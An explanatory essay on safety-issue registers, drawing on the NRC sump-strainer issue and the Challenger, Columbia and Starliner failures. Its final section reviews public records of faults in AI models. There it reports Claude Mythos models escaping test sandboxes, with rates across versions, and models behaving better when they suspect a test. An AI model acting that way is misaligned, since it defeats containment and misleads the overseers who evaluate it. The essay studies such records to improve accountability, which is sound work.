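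The NRC first made sump blockage an official safety issue in January 1979 and presented a resolution in 1985. According to the NRC's *Issue 191*, later research on boiling water reactors, another common type, revealed ways strainers could fail that the original work had not considered. The NRC therefore opened GSI-191 in September 1996. It first labeled the issue "nearly-resolved" because an action plan existed, then gave it a high priority in 1998. The first label was misleading because a plan to investigate a hazard does not lower the risk.

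Calculations in 2001 for 69 cases representing the country's pressurised water reactors confirmed that the concern was credible. In 2003 the NRC asked every operator of such a plant either to confirm that the plant met the cooling rules or to describe its interim measures. All reported measures and possible operator actions to reduce the risk. In response to a further letter in 2004, they committed to changing the strainers at all but three plants, which had recently changed theirs.

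Tests completed in 2005 showed that chemicals in the hot water could form solids and make a clog worse. Engineers also had to consider debris that could pass through the strainers and block the core itself, so a better strainer might not be enough. In 2010 the NRC's staff rejected industry tests that some plants had used to argue for assuming less debris.

NRC's *Generic Safety Issue 191, PWR Sump Performance* (2010) shows that in April 2010 the staff still aimed to close the issue within the year. They missed the target by nine years. That September, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, counted 5,132 days since the issue had opened. It also noted that NRC staff had once judged it "very likely" that the problem would keep the emergency cooling systems from working.

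That rating assumes that a pipe has broken. Plants would need the strainers only after a rare accident, so the yearly risk could be low even if the strainers were likely to clog. Suppose each of 69 reactors had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a break that required them. The chance that at least one reactor would need its strainers would be about 0.07% in one year and 1.6% over 23 years. Each extension might look reasonable even as the cumulative risk grew.

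The industry also asked the NRC to close the issue, arguing that operators would probably detect a leak before a major pipe broke. The staff refused. Emergency cooling exists for cases in which other protections have failed, so the low chance of a break did not excuse strainers that might not work.

Continued operation therefore depended mainly on the interim measures and, later, on larger strainers. In 2012 the NRC approved several ways to close the issue. One was to show that less than 15 grams of fibre would reach each fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods in the core. Plants that needed more time for tests or a risk analysis had to take additional measures until they finished. This was better than open-ended acceptance because it required extra protection in the meantime, but it still did not require plants to shut down on a fixed date.

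Removing the troublesome insulation had a drawback too, since it would expose workers to radiation. In *Generic Safety Issue 191*, Billings, Kaspar and Kee argued that the safety benefit would not justify this exposure at the South Texas Project, the plant that tested the risk-based approach for the rest of the industry. Two of them worked for the plant's operator, so they had an interest in that conclusion. But the trade-off was real, because the dose was certain and the accident would probably never happen.

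The NRC closed GSI-191 in July 2019, on the grounds that every affected plant had installed larger strainers. This was almost 23 years after it opened the issue and 40 years after it first recognised the hazard. However, the NRC lists at least a dozen sites where it had closed the strainer question but had not resolved the effects of debris inside the reactor. Anyone checking only the status of GSI-191 would miss that remaining work.

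## How tracked problems still caused mishaps

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, to faults that its staff had recorded and discussed for years. Boeing's Starliner capsule came close to disaster in 2024 after NASA accepted problems that nobody fully understood.

### Challenger: a constraint that stopped no launches

The shuttle's two boosters were made of steel segments joined end to end. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint, and the designers expected no hot gas to reach them. But in a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly when it should have closed, which could keep the second ring from sealing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. His branch chief objected in two memos, in 1978 and 1979, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger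 Accident found no reply to either.

In 1980 NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R, the category for parts that were essential to life but had a backup. Marshall changed the rating to Criticality 1 on 17 December 1982. The joint then needed a waiver, which an official at headquarters signed on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, told the commission that despite the new rating he had assumed both seals would work in most cases.

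Gas first eroded an O-ring in flight in November 1981, but Marshall did not open a record in its problem-tracking system until February 1984, after the tenth flight came back with charred rings. Engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. Because this left a margin of about 5%, they decided that the problem should not hold up launches.

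That decision was hard to reconcile with a 1980 Marshall rule. Under the rule, an open problem with a Criticality 1 part constrained launches until somebody resolved it or had good reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. But the engineers had written that more erosion was possible.

In June 1985 Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, inspected a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first O-ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, although engineers had projected a maximum of 0.070 inches before the flight. Gas had also started to erode the second O-ring. In July Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, but only for the nozzle joint. The record for the joints between booster segments, the type that later failed on Challenger, still listed no constraint.

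Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the erosion analysis was wrong for one joint, it was suspect for the other. Mulloy replied that a low-pressure leak test had missed a ring that could not seal, and that a higher-pressure test would catch this problem. But the higher pressure could also blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, giving hot gas a path to them. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights when leak-tested at the lowest pressure and on 88% when tested at the highest.

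Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint he had imposed, and he did so for each of the next six flights. He told the commission that a constraint required managers to "address" the problem at the review before each launch. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, understood the term much more strictly, to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed that the problem was under control.

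NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme's managers in Houston, but it did not. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Marshall had not had to report most other flight-safety problems to them since March 1983. The senior managers who reviewed Challenger's flight therefore did not know about the constraint or the six waivers.

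### What the closure rested on

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time, which Russell understood to mean six months or more. He wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close the O-ring problems, including test results, plans for more tests and the work of a task force. When Thiokol's project director passed the request to NASA, he noted that a full solution would take some time. When the commission asked Russell why he had proposed closing a problem that his team was still trying to fix, he said he had been asked to do it.

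Marshall's staff recorded the problems as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the accident. According to the hearing record of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they relied on Thiokol's August 1985 plan for improving the seals and a letter giving the company's reasons for closure. Neither document was evidence of a working repair, and the task force was still developing designs. Its first hot-gas test had suggested that the test chamber needed to be redesigned.

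Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear said that they had rejected Thiokol's request and that the staff who ran the tracking system had entered the closure by mistake. Mulloy also blamed this mistake for the constraint's absence from the reviews of Challenger's flight. That explanation does not quite fit the dates, because the senior review took place on 15 January, eight days before the closure. An earlier entry gave the constraint a closure date of 18 December, the day Marshall logged Thiokol's request, so the request itself may have been enough to keep the constraint out of the reviews.

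Keeping the entry open would probably not have saved Challenger, since Mulloy had already waived the constraint six times. But a seventh waiver would have left a signed record and given the reviewers another chance to ask about the rings. Challenger launched on 28 January with no such waiver on record, and all seven astronauts died after a booster joint leaked.

### Columbia: how foam became a maintenance problem

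The shuttle's fuel tank was covered in insulating foam, and its design requirements did not allow it to shed debris that could endanger the crew or vehicle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that debris had damaged the orbiter, the part that carried the astronauts, on every flight. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians replaced more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Orbiters kept returning safely with damage that technicians could repair, and managers came to see foam loss as a maintenance issue.

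Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. In June 1983 the ramp lost a 19-by-12-inch piece. NASA declared an in-flight anomaly, which meant somebody had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly after technicians repaired the orbiter. The documents for the next flight did not mention any correction to the foam.

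After another large loss of foam in 1992, two NASA offices closed the same problem for different reasons. One called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the other did not consider foam loss a safety issue. Under NASA's definition, the circumstances behind an accepted risk had to be understood and unlikely to recur. Foam loss met neither condition, because engineers were still unsure of its causes and it happened on most flights.

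On 7 October 2002, during Atlantis's STS-112 flight, the ramp shed a block of about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which hit a booster and missed the orbiter. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an in-flight anomaly, but programme managers instead gave the tank's managers an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction. The action was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's planned launch on 10 November. The deadline then slipped past the planned return of the flight after that, which was Columbia's.

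On 31 October, the tank's managers presented their case for continuing to fly. They said the ramp's design had not changed, which was wrong. They also said experienced workers had applied the foam, but that had not prevented the latest loss. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramps would not shed foam on the next flight. It counted only 61 flights, leaving out three earlier losses, and made no allowance for losses on flights without usable pictures. The board later found that the left ramp had shed foam on 7 of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of a loss on at least one of the next two flights was about 19%.

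The first of those flights returned safely. Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam from the ramp struck its left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

### Whether a different label would have helped

James Halsell, an astronaut who had managed shuttle launches, told the board that declaring an in-flight anomaly after STS-112 "would have made no difference". Managers had already ordered engineers to study and fix the problem, Fox News reported. *External tank experts recount two decades of debris shedding* (Harwood, 2003) reports that Halsell also said the tank's engineers had found no new fault in how workers made the ramp, so managers concluded that the event had not increased a risk they had already accepted.

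NASA's past behaviour partly supports Halsell. In March 1992 it launched a shuttle while a foam anomaly from the previous flight was still open. After heavy foam loss in 1997, it kept another anomaly open through nine missions while it tried corrections. Declaring an anomaly after STS-112 might therefore not have delayed any launches.

But the label did affect what people discussed. Programme rules required the review before Columbia's launch to cover unresolved anomalies but not actions, and the review documents do not discuss the foam loss on STS-112. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also thought a more serious classification might have changed how managers responded after Columbia's launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers turned them down, partly because the managers regarded foam as a maintenance issue. The board described a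 rescue or repair that might have brought the crew home.

The board has the better argument about those 16 days in orbit, even if Halsell was right about the decision to launch. Halsell also said that NASA would "absolutely" have declared an anomaly for Columbia's foam loss if the crew had returned safely. The ramp failed on both flights, but on STS-112 the foam happened to miss the orbiter. If a register rates events only by the damage they caused, the same failure will get a lower risk rating when the foam happens to miss.

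NASA's procedures made this mistake easier. Staff had to revisit a hazard analysis when they changed a design or replaced a component, but no procedure required this after an anomaly. They did not update the hazard report on foam after STS-112. A simple rule, such as revisiting the analysis after any loss of foam from the ramp, would have required engineers to consider what the next piece might hit.

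### Starliner: accepting problems without knowing the cause

Boeing developed Starliner to take astronauts to the International Space Station. Thrusters failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022, and managers accepted some anomalies as unexplained. In June 2024 Starliner flew with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, and five thrusters failed as it approached the station. The spacecraft temporarily lost the ability to control its movement in every direction, Spaceflight Now reported. It docked after some thrusters recovered.

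By August, Boeing's managers believed they understood the problems and that the crew could return in Starliner. NASA decided against it, and the astronauts, who had expected to be away for just over a week, came home with SpaceX after 286 days. Starliner landed safely without them, but investigators found that further propulsion problems during the return had left the capsule with no backup if anything else had failed.

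In a report NASA released on 19 February 2026, the investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, leadership mistakes and a poor working culture. They also found that managers had accepted some technical problems for flight without fully understanding them. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. One unnamed worker told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." A register is of little use if people stop reporting their doubts, although anonymous comments cannot show how common this was at NASA.

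NASA also declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious class, 20 months after the thrusters failed. Damage of more than $2 million is enough for this class, and Isaacman said the cost had exceeded that amount a hundredfold. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA, said the late classification had confused people about who had authority. The managers trying to complete the mission were also handling its most serious failure, and NASA did not set up an independent investigation until February 2025.

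Engineers were still looking for the technical root causes when NASA released the report. Isaacman said that NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until it had understood and corrected those causes, fully qualified the propulsion system and carried out the appropriate recommendations. These conditions are stricter than those NASA applied in 2024, because NASA can no longer accept another thruster failure without explaining it.

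### Treating survival as evidence of safety

Before Columbia's last flight, the tank's managers argued that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the ramp. The 112 flights were weak evidence about what a large piece of foam could do, because only the three with known losses had tested it. If each large loss had a 63% chance of destroying the orbiter, all three flights would still have returned safely about 5% of the time. The board eventually identified six such losses before that flight, but even with a 39% chance of disaster per loss, all six flights would have returned safely about 5% of the time. The true risk may have been far lower, but so few safe landings could not establish that.

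Engineers similarly took an O-ring that had lost some of its thickness and still sealed as evidence of a safety margin. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong. The calculated erosion limit of 0.090 inches also assumed that the first ring would seal. If it did not, gas would flow past it for longer and remove more rubber, as happened in the nozzle joint in April 1985.

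### Losing a problem through its label

A problem can get less attention when it is reclassified, even if no new evidence shows that it is safer. Shuttle staff called a problem "in-family" if they had seen, analysed and understood it before. NASA introduced the term after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. But problems that kept happening became familiar, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam loss got less attention as a result.

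Problem reports made the O-ring problem look less serious in a less formal way, by still listing the joint as 1R. The board later described this as a demotion, but the commission had found a labelling error.

Summaries can have the same effect as a wrong label. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest yet, and hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments. An 18-page briefing at Marshall identified low temperature as a concern. For the final review at headquarters, staff reduced the briefing to a single chart that left out temperature and called the risk acceptable, partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had decided more than two years earlier that the joint could not rely on its backup ring.

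### Closing a problem before fixing it

Thiokol's plan was a reasonable basis for continuing work on the O-rings, but not for closing the problem. NASA closed the 1983 foam ramp anomaly after repairing the damage, but the repair did nothing to prevent more foam from coming off. In both cases, someone had done or planned work on the problem, so closing it could look justified to anyone who did not ask what the work had achieved.

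Under JPL's two-part rating, a severe problem with such a doubtful fix would have been a Red Flag requiring the project manager's signature. NASA had much better evidence when it accepted the heat-shield risk on Artemis II.

### Making the objectors prove their case

On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F. The forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F. Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers reversed it after a private discussion. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." On earlier flights, Thiokol had been expected to prove that it was ready.

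The engineers had little data on cold joints, but the flight history was more useful than the managers realised. The managers saw no pattern in the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage, but they had left out the flights without damage. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. This was a strong reason to wait for a warmer day, although it did not prove that cold caused the damage, because other things had also changed, including the leak-test pressure.

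During Columbia's flight, managers asked engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures of the wing. This was almost impossible, because the engineers needed the pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous. In its August 2024 decision on Starliner, NASA rightly went back to requiring evidence of safety rather than evidence of danger. Boeing was confident in its explanation, but NASA did not make the crew's return depend on it.

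Requiring proof of safety has drawbacks, because anyone can raise a doubt and no test can remove every doubt. The requirement should therefore be strictest when the possible harm is severe, the conditions are new and waiting does little harm. All three were true of Challenger's launch, which could have waited for warmer weather.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the underlying process the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal (*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, 2006). After the first incident, engineers analyse the damage and conclude that the system can tolerate it. They then compare the next incident with the first one, not with the original requirement. If the damage is slightly worse but the crew returns safely, the range of acceptable damage grows.

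This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered Feynman's comparison of the shuttle decisions to Russian roulette unfair, because a player knows that the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's managers thought their analyses had shown the risk to be small. The theory explains why replacing a few reckless people would not be enough, and why a register can make things worse, since each signed acceptance becomes a precedent for the next.

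Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that applied her theory to both accidents, so the board's agreement with her is weaker support for the theory than it may seem. The dates and decisions recorded in the two investigations are better evidence, and they fit her account well.

A more serious objection is that hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Flights with no O-ring damage often followed flights with damage. Thiokol described the cold before the January 1985 launch as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which made a repeat seem unlikely. Engineers also had many other anomalies to deal with. NASA did stop flying, sometimes for months, when it found problems it considered dangerous, such as faulty wiring.

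Investigators also study the accepted problems that killed people, not the ones that never caused harm, so two accidents cannot show how often normalization leads to disaster. If a hundred other shuttle anomalies went through the same steps and turned out to be harmless, those steps would be a poor predictor of disaster.

The objection about hindsight is stronger for Columbia than for Challenger. The Columbia board found no record of growing concern about foam like the one that booster engineers had left about the O-rings. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, sent his managers a memo that they could understand without hindsight. He warned them that the nozzle failure could also happen in a joint between segments, and that the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

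Vaughan argues that a long build-up gives people more chances to intervene. To use them, people need to tell normalization from ordinary learning, since engineers often have good reasons to revise an overly cautious limit. One test is to write down, before the system is used again, the worst result the current explanation allows. If the actual result is worse, the explanation has failed, even if nobody was hurt. The explanation for O-ring erosion failed this test in June 1985, when inspectors measured more than twice the predicted maximum.

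### Warning signs in a register

Most of these signs are visible in the dates, labels and signatures, so a reviewer can find them without being an expert on the faulty part.

| Sign | What to ask | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The same person repeatedly waives a restriction | Has anyone more senior seen the waivers? | Challenger's launch constraint |
| The result was worse than the predicted maximum | Who reconsidered the explanation, and did they check similar parts? | The nozzle O-rings in 1985 |
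| The deadline for finding a cause falls after the next use | What makes it safe to continue until then? | Foam loss on STS-112 |
| The closure cites a plan, or a repair of the damage | Which test showed that the cause was gone? | O-rings in 1986; foam in 1983 |
| Similar events have different labels | Did the risk change, or only the outcome? | Foam loss on STS-112 |
| The case for acceptance relies on a backup | Does the current criticality rating agree? | The January 1985 O-ring damage |
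| An unexplained fault returns in the same system | Why should the earlier acceptance still stand? | Starliner's thrusters |
| Many old problems close at about the same time | Did someone set a target for closures? | Marshall's request in December 1985 |

Well-run programmes will show some of these signs too. A deadline may slip because a test machine broke, and a manager may have good reasons to renew a waiver. A reviewer would therefore learn more from reading the entries with the most severe possible outcomes, each from the first report to the latest decision, than from counting the signs. The reviewer should include closed entries, because a search limited to open problems on the day before Challenger's launch could have missed the O-rings. The reviewer should also compare the entries with the original requirement.

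## What is recorded about problems in deployed AI models

NASA's tracking system recorded the O-ring erosion, so investigators could follow the problem from its first entry to its mistaken closure. Developers of advanced AI models also describe many faults publicly, but a reader has to piece together a fault's history from several kinds of document. These models, which include those behind chatbots, increasingly carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. Their faults are often tendencies that training failed to remove, such as asserting a falsehood when instructed to or working around a restriction to finish a task.

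### What developers publish

A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests its developer ran before release. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that publish system cards, while Google relies mainly on model cards and separate safety documents. OpenAI's cards cover a model's abilities and limits, safety tests before and after release, and evaluations by outside groups. The documents have no common structure, which makes it hard for customers to compare different companies' products.

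Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out how the company will handle the most serious risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Under the version adopted in February 2026, Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover all its models together, whereas a system card covers only a new model. It published the first report that month, and a new one is due every three to six months. If a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must also discuss how the model affects the previous risk report, according to a summary by hugobowne, in *Section 2*. This requirement triggers a re-evaluation, although Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

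Developers also write up incidents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and cyberattacks. Its case studies describe what attackers tried to do, so if several attackers used the same weakness, a reader might have to compare cases to notice it.

In its advice to lawmakers, Anthropic recommends that developers publish a safety framework, a system card for each major release and a risk report at least every six months, and that they report critical incidents to the government. A developer could do all of this without keeping a public list of open faults.

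### Following one fault through three models

Anthropic releases its strongest model as Claude Fable for general use and as Claude Mythos, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published in September, describes an incident during testing by an outside partner. Mythos 5.1 was running in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and exploited a vulnerability to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident "low severity". The card's summary records the model version, the circumstances and the rating, but not a reference number, an owner or whether anyone repaired the vulnerability.

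Two months later, Anthropic released version 5.2 with results from a test of similar behaviour. The test included more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox.

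| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

At these rates, Mythos 5 would escape about 700 times in 1,800 scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 about 56 times. Anthropic put all five models through the same test, so readers can compare the newest figure, 3.1%, with the earlier ones and tell whether it is an improvement. They could not tell from the newest figure alone.

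The figures provide little information about the September incident, though. The test measured whether a model would use things that testers had left outside the sandbox, while the partner had seen a model exploit a weakness in the sandbox itself. A model could stop using passwords it finds and still look for software flaws. A shared reference number would show readers whether Anthropic treats the two problems as the same fault.

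The lower rate may also not carry over to ordinary use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. This probably does not explain the whole drop, since Opus 5.5 voiced such suspicion less often and had nearly the same rate.

Older models can also stay in service after a better one appears. Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and Opus 5 answers the biology requests it blocks. The five-model comparison includes neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5. As with the Medfusion pumps that still ran old software, a fault's status has to be recorded for each version in use.

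### How one risk rating changed

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk is easier to follow because the company repeats it in successive documents. Misalignment risk is the risk that a model causes catastrophic harm by pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | First risk report | Very low |
| April | Risk report on Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
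| 9 June | System card for version 5 | Low |
| 25 June | Correction to that card | Very low |
| August | Second risk report | Low |
| September | System card for version 5.1 | Low |
| November | System card for version 5.2 | Low |

The June correction is visible because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5 has a dated list of changes. Without that list, someone who read the card on 10 June and again in July would have found a different rating and no note that it had been changed.

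The August increase came after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent incidents as its reason for the increase. According to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The letter also states that Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

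When Anthropic changed the June rating to "very low", at least one of the incidents that later led to a higher rating had already happened, and the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had reviewed. The change may only have corrected a drafting mistake, but a rating can reflect only the evidence that someone has reviewed, and it was another company's disclosure that prompted the search. According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests it would have found the incidents on its own, which is a reasonable inference from the timing.

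Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, to block requests for help with biological weapons. The August report also disclosed that for eleven months these classifiers did not run on traffic from the company's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised a previous rating of chemical and biological risk after learning of it.

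Anthropic voluntarily reconsidered an earlier judgement and published the result. A military programme would also have required a new sign-off on the higher risk.

Some changes of status are recorded where few people would look, so anyone who follows only the system cards can miss them. In the November system card, Anthropic concluded that version 5.2 did not speed up its own research enough to cross one of the policy's thresholds. The next day, Anthropic disclosed in an update to a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found the filing and argued that the released model had probably crossed the threshold too.

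### The record compared with a register

The table compares the fields of a usable register entry with the nearest things in the developers' public documents.

| Field | Nearest public equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | Numbered claims in Anthropic's argument about misalignment risk | The numbers belong to parts of the argument, not to faults |
| Owner | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; senior executives at Microsoft | The role covers a whole policy or area of risk |
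| Rating | "Low severity" for the sandbox incident; "low" for misalignment risk | The first rates an event and the second a whole category of risk |
| Acceptance decision | OpenAI's leadership decides after advice from its Safety Advisory Group | The decision is about a model, which may have many faults |
| Review date | Anthropic's next risk report | No date for a particular fault |
| Later status | Repeated tests and lists of corrections | Readers have to match faults by their descriptions |

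In November Anthropic went through the numbered claims in its argument and identified which ones the new model weakened, so a reader can look up the same claim in the next card. This shows that stable references are practical, and a developer could number faults in the same way.

Acceptance is the hardest field to fill in from public documents. In April, Anthropic disclosed errors in its own work on Mythos Preview. It judged that they posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models". This conditional acceptance is better than an open-ended one, but it does not specify a model or a test score, so nobody outside the company can tell when the condition has been met. Version 5 came out in June. With a register entry, someone would have had to decide whether that model was capable enough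 for the April judgement to expire.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report and expected Anthropic to update the public version. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them, which is a useful practice that developers could copy.

Developers may well keep better records internally. Some details of a fault would help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold them for a while. But a public entry could omit the method of attack and still include a number, a rating and a status.

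### How safety frameworks handle risks found after release

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process each counted for a quarter of the total score. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

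One criterion covers new risks found after release. Half of it concerns whether the company has a process for finding them, and half whether it has a way of adding them to its risk assessments. The table shows this score next to the overall result and two other scores that matter for a register.

| Company | Overall | New risks after release | Named risk owners | Risk tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
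| Anthropic | 34% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 63% | 10% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 75% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | 10% | 10% |

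Meta did best on new risks because it described regular exercises for imagining threats and committed to designing new tests for any threats found. However, Meta would add a new risk only if a model could carry out an entire threat scenario, which would exclude the risk from a model that only made the hardest step much easier.

Anthropic had the highest overall score but one of the lowest scores for new risks. This is possible because the new-risks criterion makes up only 1.25% of the overall score. It counts for a tenth of the monitoring score, which is half of the risk treatment score, which is a quarter of the total.

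OpenAI and NVIDIA both received tracking scores of 75%, but for different things. OpenAI described tests that detect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, while NVIDIA described a repository of potential hazards linked to the things they could affect, which is much closer to a hazard log.

The researchers scored only the frameworks, so the scores are best read as a measure of what each company has publicly committed to. A company with a vague document would score badly even if its internal practices were good, and a company could break its promises and still score well. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework.

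Some of those commitments have since changed. The researchers assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and its new policy of February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause development unilaterally. The new policy also introduced the risk reports, and the August report covered a problem found after release. That might not improve Anthropic's 5% score, because the criterion covers new kinds of risk, and a missing filter for biological weapons is a new fault in how a known risk is handled. A company could therefore score 100% on this criterion without keeping track of any known faults.

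### Are evaluations the beginning of a hazard log?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, University of York, 2026) argues that AI developers already record much of the information a hazard log would hold. They run evaluations, write publicly about safety concerns, and publish system cards that describe potential risks and how they reduced them. A linked tracking system would then assign actions to reduce each risk not considered acceptable.

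Their larger complaint is that safety cases for AI models tend to start too late, relying on tests that found nothing dangerous in the finished model. They argue that in aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests are only one part of the evidence. A hazard log should therefore start before training and continue until the developer retires the model.

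An illustrative example is a model that has learned about chemical and biological weapons from its training data. The developer cannot remove all such material, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still get through, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules. Throughout, the developer documents how it addressed the remaining risk. A risk owner then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

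Training on human feedback, however, can make a model more sycophantic, meaning it tells people what they want to hear. In the researchers' account, the owner might accept this in exchange for fewer dangerous answers. A log would need an entry for each hazard and a link between them. If the developer later found another way to prevent dangerous answers, the link would help somebody notice that the reason for tolerating sycophancy no longer applied.

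Deciding what belongs in the log is harder. Some researchers consider only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold. An aviation engineer would record the fault and rate its severity separately, which seems the better approach for AI too. If the log includes only catastrophic faults, minor ones can grow with no record of where they started.

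AI developers also lack agreed safety requirements. For carmakers, an international standard sets how rigorous their work must be for a given hazard. AI has no equivalent, so each company writes its own test for whether a risk is acceptable, as BD did with its pump.

The York paper is right that the raw material exists, but it covers this in only a few sentences and may understate the remaining work. A system card can contain hundreds of results. Someone would have to decide which describe faults, merge duplicates and give each fault an owner. They would also have to update the entries whenever a new model came out, and Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November.

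### Numbered hazards and reports from outsiders

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a system card that developers keep up to date. Each safety problem would get an AI Safety Hazard number, or ASH ID. They modelled these IDs on the CVE numbers used for software security vulnerabilities, which let a software maker, a customer and a newspaper refer to the same flaw without confusion. The card would also be machine-readable, so a customer's software could automatically check whether a product had a known hazard.

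With the numbers, readers could follow the sandbox fault from one card to the next. But the proposal emphasizes communicating flaws that developers have already fixed, and customers need to know about unfixed flaws at least as much. The same group earlier suggested that a model's documentation should have a "scope" that excludes known issues its maker cannot or does not intend to resolve. Telling customers about such limits is sensible, but leaving them out of the hazard list would be a mistake. Faults that nobody plans to fix stay in service, and the FDA's list of unresolved anomalies consists entirely of such faults.

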